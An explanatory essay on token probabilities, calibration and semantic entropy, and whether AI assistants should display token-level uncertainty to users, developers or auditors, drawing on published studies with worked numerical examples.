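# Should AI assistants show token-level uncertainty to users and overseers?

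## What token probabilities are and who might see them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one piece at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every piece it could write next. The company that runs the model, its provider, can record these probabilities, but the person reading the answer usually sees only the words.

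Assistants write false statements as fluently as true ones, so showing users where token probabilities drop might help them know which part of an answer to check. Overseers (the organisations that deploy an assistant, outside auditors and regulators) might want the same probabilities for other purposes. Whether either group should see these probabilities depends first on what they are.

### How a model writes

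Language models work in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For example, a model might build "uncertainty" out of "un", "certain" and "ty". Lecture slides from Stanford University describe writing as a two-step loop. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software then draws one token from that distribution. The software adds the new token to the text and the loop starts again.

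The probabilities begin as raw scores, called logits, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ is a setting called temperature, which is 1 in the example below. Exponentiation makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities. A token's probability therefore measures only how it compares with the other tokens, and the probabilities total 100% even when every available continuation is bad.

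A University of Washington lecture contrasts two ways to pick a token from the distribution: greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and sampling, which draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Pure sampling occasionally produces nonsense, as in the lecture's example, where "The city of Paris is" continues with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Two common remedies exclude improbable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable tokens that together hold, say, 90% of the probability.

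Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. At $T = 0.5$ the three probabilities above become 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at $T = 2$ they become 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%. A low temperature makes an assistant's answers more repeatable, whether they are right or wrong.

Software usually reports these figures as logprobs, the natural logarithms of token probabilities. A logprob of 0 means certainty, −0.69 means 50% and −4.6 means 1%. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms conveniently turn that product into a sum. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a recipe for programmers, adds up the logprobs of a sequence and exponentiates the total to get its joint probability. Joint probabilities shrink quickly with length. If every token in a 100-token answer had a probability of 97%, the whole answer's probability would be just under 5%, mostly because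 of its length. For this reason, many tools use the average logprob per token.

A provider can also return top-k logprobs, which are the logprobs of the k most probable tokens at each position, whether or not the model used them. Google's interface lets a developer set k from 1 to 20.

### A restaurant comment

Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a Google guide for developers, works through a small case. The text to classify is "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The model must reply with one of three labels, and the guide supposes that it returns these logprobs:

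| Label | Logprob | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | −0.0214 | 97.9% |
| Positive | −4.8219 | 0.8% |
| Negative | −5.6293 | 0.4% |

Each value in the last column is the exponential of the one before it, so $e^{-0.0214} \approx 0.979$. The three probabilities add up to about 99.0%. The other 1% presumably belongs to other tokens, such as fragments of words. For example, when OpenAI's recipe classifies a headline about a mayor and public transport, the second most likely token, after "Politics", is "Polit".

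Strictly, 97.9% is the probability that this model's next token is "Neutral", given this exact request. If the software sampled that token a thousand times at temperature 1, about 979 of the samples would be "Neutral". "Neutral" is also about 120 times as probable as "Positive".

The 97.9% figure is the probability the model gave to the label "neutral". It doesn't show that the comment is neutral or that 97.9% of people would label it that way, and many readers would probably hear mild disappointment in it. The request in Dong's example contains the comment and the permitted labels but doesn't define "neutral", so the probability partly reflects how the model learned to use the word in training. Dong describes the model as "highly confident in its choice", which is fair only if "choice" means the choice of label. OpenAI is more careful, saying that this kind of confidence measures certainty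 in the classification, not whether the classification is correct. In longer answers, a token's probability is a worse measure of confidence in a claim, because the same claim can be worded in many ways.

### Calibration

We can check a figure like 97.9% only as part of a large batch of such figures, because any single label is either right or wrong. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove correct. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formulation, in which answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time.

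Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions. It attaches 90% to 60 of its answers, and 48 of those (80%) turn out to be correct. It attaches 60% to the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are correct. The second group is perfectly calibrated and the first is overconfident by ten points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights each by the size of its group:

$$0.6 \times |0.80 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.60 - 0.60| = 0.06$$

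Confidence scores can have a low calibration error without helping users find wrong answers. An assistant that is right 72% of the time and gives every answer a score of 72% has a calibration error of zero, but its right and wrong answers all have the same score.

Calibration applies to any source of confidence, including verbalised confidence, which a model states in its answer as words or a number. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models for such numbers across six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. This result may not hold for the models' logprobs.

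### Reasoning models

Many current assistants use reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before the answer. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* puts the length at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning. OpenAI does not return this text to developers, who can get only a summary. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that the hidden reasoning is ordinary text that the model writes before its final answer, and that software then routes it into a separate stream.

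This matters because each token's probability depends on all the text before it, including text the reader never sees. Write $q$ for the question, $w$ for the working-out and $a$ for the answer. The logprobs of the visible answer give $P(a \mid q, w)$, the probability of the answer after one particular working-out. A user would more likely want to know how probable the answer was from the question alone:

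$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_w P(w \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, w)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning on a question concludes "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time, and the final token copies that conclusion with 99% probability. Any single reply would show 99% for its final token, even though the probability of "A" given the question is about 60%.

ELI5's *Visualize Token Probabilities and Model Confidence in LLM Predictions*, a tutorial for a tool that colours tokens by logprob, contains a real example of this. It gives GPT-4o a description of a table lamp and requires a price, which the description doesn't mention. Asked directly, the model answers 150.00 with low probability, and two more runs produce 199.99 and 165.00. When the model is instead told to analyse the likely price first, it estimates a range of $150 to $300 and picks $225, and the tokens of the final price then look nearly certain. The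 price is still just as much a guess, but the uncertainty is now in the analysis, which the reader can see in this case. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and if a reasoning model hid its analysis, the reader would see only a confident price.

Michael and colleagues had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but found that once an answer appears in the model's reasoning, the probability of the final token is badly biased. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, calls the distribution over answer tokens in reasoning models "heavily saturated", meaning that nearly all the probability falls on one option. One way around this is to use the token probabilities from the whole reasoning. In tests on mathematical questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports lower calibration error for such measures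 than for the answer's tokens alone, though in some settings the margins of error overlap. When the reasoning is hidden, only the provider can compute these measures.

### Four proposals

The most visible proposal is to colour the words of an answer in the chat window. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, built a typical version for an experiment. Their software drops punctuation, averages the logprobs of the tokens in each word, and converts the average into an uncertainty score, $1 - e^{\text{logprob}}$. Darker red marks higher uncertainty, hovering over a word shows the exact value, and a slider hides everything below a chosen threshold. The display is meant to help users find and check the parts of an answer that may be wrong. *U-Lens* (2026) has the same aim. It marks words, sentences or longer segments, and adds a panel that ranks which uncertainties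 to look at first.

Even the simple version involves choices that a user would not notice, such as how to combine the probabilities of a word's tokens. If the three tokens of "uncertainty" had probabilities of 90%, 50% and 90%, averaging their logprobs would give the word an uncertainty of 26%. Multiplying the probabilities would give an uncertainty of about 60%, because the model had only about a 40% chance of writing those three tokens in a row.

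A second proposal replaces the colours with one score for the whole answer. Readers get a quick sense of how far to trust the reply, but they can't see which sentence is doubtful in an otherwise sound paragraph. The score need not come from token probabilities. A designer can average the logprobs, sample several answers and measure their agreement, or ask the model how confident it is. Villavicencio and colleagues asked the model and displayed its stated percentage as a red bar, so comparing their coloured words with their bar also means comparing two kinds of number. They argue that this reflects how such displays work in practice, which seems reasonable, but it makes it harder to attribute any difference to the level of detail alone.

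Providers can instead return logprobs to developers, the people who build products on top of a model, and leave the chat window as it is. Some providers do this for some models. Developers can then use the logprobs to automate decisions. Dong suggests accepting a classification only when its probability exceeds a level such as 90%, and sending a case to a human reviewer when the top two logprobs are close. End users would see no numbers, but they would benefit from fewer bad decisions if the thresholds work. The restaurant comment would pass the 90% test without review, which is a reason to tune such thresholds on real cases first. Developers can also use the logprobs to build the coloured text or the single score themselves, so a provider that returns logprobs has partly settled the first two proposals as well.

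The most restrictive proposal gives token probabilities only to auditors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box (sending prompts and reading outputs), grey-box (which adds limited views of the internals, including logits and logprobs) and white-box (full access). It argues for grey-box access in some evaluations because probabilities let an auditor estimate directly what a model tends to do, while a black-box auditor has to sample and count. If a model has one chance in 10,000 of giving a particular dangerous reply, an auditor who can only sample needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. An auditor who has the logprobs of that reply's tokens can add them up to get the log of its probability. Restricting access to vetted auditors also addresses a security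 concern, since outsiders can use logprobs to work out details of a model's design. At present, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers decide what access third parties get, and it is often only black-box.

In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) offer coloured token probabilities to auditors who do not program, such as compliance officers, arguing that transparency is always transparency "for someone". Their display resembles the one proposed for chat users and presents the same difficulty, because a compliance officer may want to know whether a medical claim is true, while token probabilities measure how likely the text is. They are better suited to an auditor looking for a rare dangerous reply, who needs to know how likely the model is to produce a piece of text. A logprob measures this directly, at least when the model writes no hidden reasoning first.

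## Why a token's probability is not the model's confidence in a claim

Someone who asks an assistant a factual question usually wants to know how likely the answer is to be true, however it is worded. Token probabilities don't measure this semantic confidence directly, because a logprob applies to a particular string. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) illustrates the difference with a person who thinks a vaccine will probably work, and whose confidence is in the vaccine rather than in the string "vaccine".

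A token's probability can differ from the model's confidence in a claim for at least six reasons. Some make true claims look doubtful and others make false claims look certain, so a designer can't fix a display by raising or lowering every score.

### Many wordings for one meaning

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so different wordings of the same answer must split probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) names this effect after the wordings, or "surface forms", that compete. One of its examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options of a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath is sensible, but a language model also gives probability to "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which are more common phrases and aren't on the list.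 "Whirlpool bath" may therefore get less probability than "puddle".

When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" among the options, "Canada" gets the higher probability.

In a chat answer, a token may have a low probability only because the model could have said the same thing another way. This problem is worst for claims with many paraphrases. Lin and colleagues note that one can sometimes add up the probabilities of all the paraphrases, but that a complex claim has too many to list.

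Holtzman and colleagues propose a correction for multiple-choice questions. They divide the probability of an answer given the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is". A rare phrase like "whirlpool bath" has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. The ratio helps rank a list of options, but it can exceed 1, so a display couldn't show it as a percentage.

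The problem affects auditors too. Every paraphrase of a dangerous reply would be just as dangerous, so adding up the token logprobs of one wording gives only a lower bound on the log probability of a reply with that meaning.

### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, deal with the problem by adding up probabilities by meaning. Their measure builds on entropy, which describes how spread out a distribution is. Entropy is 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over meanings:

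$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $s$ is a particular string of words, and $c$ is a set of strings that all mean the same thing. Suppose a model can answer a question about the capital of France in four ways:

| Answer | Probability | Meaning | Probability of the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris" | 0.5 | Paris | 0.9 |
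| "It's Paris" | 0.3 | Paris | (included above) |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.1 | Paris | (included above) |
| "Lyon" | 0.1 | Lyon | 0.1 |

The entropy over the four wordings is

$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.17 \text{ nats,}$$

and the entropy over the two meanings is

$$-(0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.33 \text{ nats.}$$

Over 70% of the apparent uncertainty was about phrasing.

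Nobody can list every string a model might write, so Kuhn and colleagues estimate the measure from a sample of answers. They group two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" alone doesn't imply "The capital of France is Paris", but as a reply to the question it does. A small separate model makes these judgements. When the researchers labelled 300 answers by hand, their labels matched the model's 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Fewer than 20 sampled answers are often enough, though generating them still multiplies the computation needed for a reply. The result is one score for the question, so it doesn't show a user which word to check.

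Semantic entropy can also miss errors. If all four strings in the table had meant "Lyon", it would have been 0 even though the answer was wrong. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) explains this by splitting uncertainty into two parts. It derives semantic entropy as the aleatoric part, the spread in one given model's answers. Semantic entropy leaves out the epistemic part, which comes from not knowing whether that model is the right one. Another model that fits the training data equally well might answer differently, and sampling the first model again won't reveal that.

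### Free choices

Some tokens have low probabilities because the model had many acceptable options. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of naming a new variable in a program. "Total", "result" and "count" might all work, so none of them can have a very high probability, and a programmer may mistake the low figure for a sign of an error. In one of the paper's illustrations, the program has a 1 where it needs a −1, but highlighting by token probability marks the function's name, which isn't necessarily wrong.

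A model can give a correct answer a low probability because other answers are also correct. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 on arithmetic questions, including some with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". A model that chose evenly among the 46 such primes would always be right, but each answer would have a probability of about 2%. On the questions with several right answers, the gap between GPT-3's answer probabilities and its accuracy averaged 34 percentage points, mostly because the probabilities were too low. On multiplication and division questions with one right answer, the gap was 9 points. The two sets also differed in difficulty, so the number of right answers may not explain the whole difference.

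In ordinary prose, a model's uncertainty about the next word can have several sources. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them using a biography. At a given point, the model might give either the year someone graduated or the subject she studied. If it gives the subject, it might write "art" or "painting". It might also be uncertain between "painting" and "acting", and only this last kind of uncertainty suggests a factual mistake.

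Their measure, claim-conditioned probability, tries to isolate it. The software takes the likeliest alternatives to a word and substitutes each one into the sentence. A second model then classifies each new sentence as implying the original, contradicting it or doing neither. The score is

$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of alternatives that imply the original}}{\text{probability of alternatives that imply or contradict it}}$$

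where the original word counts among those that imply it. Suppose a model has written "She graduated in" and gives "painting" 30%, "art" 10%, "sculpture" 10% and "1995" 50%. The raw probability of "painting" is 30%. For the new measure, "art" counts as the same claim, "sculpture" counts as a contradiction and "1995" drops out because it would begin a different claim. The score is therefore 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

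Fadeeva and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biography of Madonna that gives the wrong number of awards. Their measure flags the wrong number, while plain token probabilities flag a true claim instead. They selected this example, so it shows what the measure can do but not how often it works. Developers also need the top-k logprobs to use the measure, because the chosen word's logprob alone doesn't show what the alternatives were.

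### Earlier words taken as given

Each token's probability takes all the earlier text for granted, including any mistakes in it. Suppose a model is writing about a Swiss chemist and doesn't have much information on her childhood. It gives "Basel" a probability of 20% as her home town, and the software happens to sample it. The model then adds that she grew up beside the Rhine, giving "Rhine" 95%, because Basel is on the Rhine. If the model had picked another town, it would have mentioned the Rhine only 2% of the time. The probability of a biography that puts her childhood beside the Rhine is

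$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.02 \approx 0.21$$

A display that colours improbable words would mark "Basel" and leave "Rhine" clear. That does little harm if the reader checks "Basel" and finds the mistake. But a marked word can also look like a choice of style. After "The film", a model might give "received" 70% and "won" 30%. If the software samples "won", the words "an Academy Award" may follow with high probability because such sentences often continue that way. If the film was only nominated, the display would faintly colour "won", which looks like a harmless choice of verb, and leave "an Academy Award" clear.

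This makes the previous problem harder to solve, because an improbable word may be a free choice or the point where an answer went wrong, and its probability doesn't distinguish the two. It also means that the absence of colour isn't much reassurance to a chat user, since an answer that has gone wrong looks more certain the more coherently it continues.

### Combining the pieces

Multiplying the probabilities of "Basel" and "Rhine" would restore some of the doubt, so it matters how software combines token probabilities, even within one word. If a surname's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.99, their joint probability is 0.45, but the length-normalised score, which averages the logprobs, is 0.76.

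Adding predictable words changes the comparison further. The right-hand column below adds seven tokens, such as the rest of a stock phrase, each with a probability of 0.99.

| Rule | The three tokens | With seven easy tokens added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Average the logprobs | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Take the lowest | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average has risen from 0.76 to 0.92, although the model's confidence in the surname hasn't changed. Multiplying the probabilities avoids this dilution but gives every long answer a low score. Kuhn and colleagues point out that averaging amounts to assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. They think this is sometimes roughly true, but note that the practice has little theoretical justification so far.

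In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how averaging over a whole response dilutes the signal from the answer token. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reasoned through graduate-level science questions and then chose one of four letters. The responses averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer. In a subsample, the average entropy per token was 0.2232 nats for the whole response and 0.2237 without the answer token, while the entropy at the answer token was 0.0536. The overall average therefore barely reflected the answer, and Bahuguna concludes that it mostly measures fluency. A confidence score for a long chat reply would have the same defect if a designer computed it by averaging over every token.

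### Training and sampling settings

What a probability represents also depends on how developers trained the model. A base model has learned only to predict text. Suppose that, in contexts like the present one, the text continues with answer A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. If the model gives A the probability $p$, its average training loss is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.7$. The training itself therefore pushes the model's probability towards the true frequency.

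Developers then usually turn the base model into an assistant with further training, called post-training, which often rewards good answers. If A is right 70% of the time and a right answer earns one point, the average reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which is highest at $p = 1$. A model that fully optimised this reward would always answer A, with a probability of 100%, and would be right 70% of the time. Real training may stop well short of that, but it pushes in that direction. The probability then describes which answer the model has learned to give, and no longer how often that answer is right.

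Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models' confidence in the meaning of their answers matched their accuracy, across more than 650 combinations of models, questions and answer styles. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models, even small ones, were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base version and one fine-tuned on example conversations were better calibrated than one trained further on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

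The results for base models are the best argument that token probabilities contain semantic confidence, provided the probabilities of answers with the same meaning are added together. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibration with the same loss argument as above. If a base model were systematically too sure of its majority answers, a simple adjustment would reduce its loss, and training should already have made it. However, this argument doesn't hold for post-trained models, such as those people use in ChatGPT or Gemini.

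Sampling settings can change the figures again, even if the model stays the same. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%, however close the second token was. In the earlier three-token example, nucleus sampling with a 90% cut-off would drop the third token and rescale the other two, raising the top token from 66.5% to 73.1%. A developer who receives a logprob therefore needs to know whether the software computed it before or after these steps.

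The same model with the same settings may give different outputs on different hosts. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied models that judge whether a body of evidence supports a claim. Xu ran one open model, gpt-oss-120b, through two hosting routes with the same prompts and greedy decoding, which should remove the randomness. The two routes gave the same verdict in only 217 of 279 cases. This test of one model on two routes doesn't show how common such differences are, but it is a reason to retest a confidence threshold before using it on another host.

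### After long reasoning

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) use the term "implicit answer conditioning" for the way reasoning inflates the final answer's probability. They studied models that answer questions about images. In one example, the correct measurement is 2 inches, but the model answers 3 both with and without reasoning. As the reasoning converges on 3, the probability of that answer rises sharply and ends up higher than when the model answered without reasoning. Length alone doesn't explain this, since longer reasoning went with lower confidence on average.

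A model's conclusion often appears long before its reasoning ends. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) collected trial answers from five models as they reasoned. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model's trial answer first matched its final one. When the model then writes its final answer, it is close to copying a conclusion it had already reached.

When a model explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, the probability of the verdict token may reveal little about its uncertainty. Xu's judge models reasoned first, then said whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. Over 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In 57 of these cases, the benchmark's label was "conflicting" but the model judged that the evidence supported or refuted the claim.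 "Conflicting" wasn't among the 20 most probable tokens in any of the 57, so a developer inspecting those tokens would have seen no sign of it. Xu warns that this doesn't show the model never considered "conflicting", since it had already made its decision during the reasoning.

A model can even be nearly certain of one answer in one run and of a different answer in another. Bahuguna sampled 64 responses to each of 198 questions. For each response that disagreed with the most common answer, he measured the margin between the logprobs of the chosen letter and the next-best letter. On the held-out test questions, the median margin was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of more than 700 million to one. Across the whole set of questions, Bahuguna found slightly larger margins for correct answers, but he couldn't detect a difference between right and wrong answers to the same question. He tested only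 one small model without special training in reasoning.

Running the model several times and comparing the answers seems the natural remedy, and Welch and colleagues found that agreement between runs stayed reliable with reasoning and often improved. But Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that reasoning also made wrong answers more likely to match. He sampled eight answers to each problem in five sets from two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing anything else, and the effect appeared in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two of the smaller model's wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51%. If wrong answers agree, semantic entropy is low and the user is falsely reassured.

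The two findings are compatible because Althoubi also found that reasoning reduced the share of problems on which the model was mostly wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. Agreement can therefore remain a good guide overall, even though the model is more likely to repeat the errors that remain after reasoning. The answer's logprob was a worse guide. In the smaller model, a higher logprob was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. If a developer set a logprob threshold with reasoning off and kept it after turning reasoning on, the threshold would favour wrong answers.

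The share of a model's answers that agree after reasoning can also understate how reliable the majority answer is. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead over the others.

### Answers from a fixed list

Many of these objections weaken when the answer is a single token from a fixed list, such as A, B, C or D, or "Neutral", "Positive" or "Negative". Each answer has only one permitted wording, so paraphrases don't divide its probability. There are no separate token probabilities to combine, and the token's probability doesn't depend on earlier words of the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues also note that one token holds the entire response to a multiple-choice question, and that a base model's probabilities for the options are often calibrated. This helps developers who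 sort texts or route requests more than it helps people who read chat answers, which are rarely one token long.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows when a developer can ignore paraphrases. Paraphrases can't change which option wins if the probability outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for strings outside the list. Even if all of those strings meant "puddle", its total would rise only to 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still win. The restaurant comment in Google's guide also meets this condition, with about 1% outside the three labels and a gap of 97 points.

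Listing the options in the prompt makes the test easier to pass, because it shows the model which wording to use. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt also included two worked examples, paraphrases could have changed the answers of instruction-tuned models in at most 5% of cases. But listing the options substantially reduced accuracy for OPT 30B and one version of GPT-3.

A fixed list of labels doesn't undo the effects of post-training, and it helps little if the model reasons first, as Bahuguna's questions with four lettered answers show. When Xu asked a judge model to reply with a single letter, the letter wasn't always the first token. When it was, the next most probable tokens were punctuation marks and fragments of words, while the other three letters had logprobs between −24 and −30. A developer therefore has to find the letter's position and compare only the permitted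 labels.

The list of labels must also include the right answer. Xu gave a panel of three judges claims with conflicting evidence. When the judges had only three labels, none of them "conflicting", the panel declared the claim supported or refuted 88.7% of the time. Adding "conflicting" reduced this to 18.7%. Token probabilities are only relative to the other options, so a developer can't tell from a high score for "refuted" that the right label is missing.

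## How well token probabilities predict errors

A token's probability can differ from the chance that a claim is true. To measure how much this matters in practice, researchers give models questions with known answers and check whether the wrong answers have lower confidence scores. Token probabilities predict errors fairly well when answers are short and the model doesn't reason first. They do worse on long answers, and often do little better than chance when a model works through a task in many steps.

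### Two yardsticks

Most studies report expected calibration error (ECE), AUROC or both. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy described earlier, often computed over ten groups of answers. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

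Suppose an assistant answers five questions. Its three right answers have confidence scores of 95%, 90% and 70%, and its two wrong answers have 80% and 60%. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The average confidence is 79% and the accuracy is 60%, so with all five answers in one group the ECE is 0.19. If we divided every score by ten, the AUROC would stay at 0.83 but the ECE would rise to 0.52.

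A display that colours an answer's least certain words mainly needs a high AUROC, because the colours depend on how the words rank by certainty. A display that shows users a figure such as "90%" needs a low ECE as well.

### Early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities for the letters were well calibrated, even when the questions involved hard logic. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The same problem may arise when a developer's list of labels includes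 "other".

For free-text answers, the researchers introduced a measure called P(True). The model answers a question, then a second prompt shows the model its answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model gives to "A" is the confidence score. Without worked examples, most scores were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, the scores were reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the average answer. Showing the model several of its own answers to the same question also helped, though less for code and mathematics than for short answers.

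Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. A predictor trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on story completion. Training on more kinds of tasks raised the AUROC to 0.75 on school mathematics and 0.85 on story completion.

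In a brief test, a post-trained model was poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. When a question has two options, this change turns a probability of 99% into 86%. It doesn't change which of two answers to such questions has the higher probability, so it can reduce expected calibration error (ECE) without helping anyone find the errors.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to compare the model's calibration before and after post-training. The base model's probabilities for the answer letters closely matched its accuracy, but post-training "hurts calibration significantly". One-letter answers avoid the problems with paraphrases and long text, so this is strong evidence against showing users the raw probabilities of post-trained models.

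Calibration also varied greatly between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, tested whether grouping answers by meaning helps to find errors. They gave six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters questions from five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple mathematics. The models answered in one sentence, and the researchers sampled ten answers to each question to compute the semantic entropy. They averaged the AUROC over all 30 combinations of model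 and question set:

| Measure | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with worked examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

The first and third measures differ mainly in the grouping, so paraphrases seem to have hidden much useful information. A simpler version of semantic entropy, which counts how many of the ten answers share each meaning and ignores their probabilities, did about as well, so developers can use this method without logprobs.

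Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change from one run to the next. For example, when asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right one and sometimes a wrong one. The method misses errors that a model makes consistently. It can also raise false alarms. In one case, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service launched.

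The researchers also tested longer text, using 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Software turned each claim into questions and sampled three new answers to each question. The counting version of semantic entropy ranked the claims better than P(True) did, and better than asking GPT-4 whether each was likely to be true. GPT-4 didn't return token probabilities at the time, so the researchers couldn't compare their method with ordinary entropy.

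### Multiple choice

When a model doesn't reason first, its logprobs can still help a developer predict errors on multiple-choice questions. Kumaran tested four models this way, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on a hard successor to MMLU and on factual questions adapted to multiple choice. Confidence based on the probabilities of the answer letters had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. The models' stated confidence did worse, at 0.51 to 0.68 when they gave a number and 0.53 to 0.65 when they used a scale of ten labels. On one test, Gemma 4 stated a confidence of 100 in more than 98% of cases.

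Kumaran later showed each model its answer and let it choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". The model's stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. An assistant that says it is 95% sure may mostly be indicating that it would choose to give its answer.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Many of the post-trained models, though not Mistral's, put almost all the probability on one letter for almost every question. Müller and colleagues argue that these models' probabilities no longer contain any information that could separate right answers from wrong ones, so raising the temperature can't help. This seems too strong, because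 AUROC depends on how answers rank, and 99.99% still ranks above 99.9% even though a calibration plot groups them together. Kumaran's results suggest that some of this ranking survives post-training, though a user who saw the two figures would learn very little from them.

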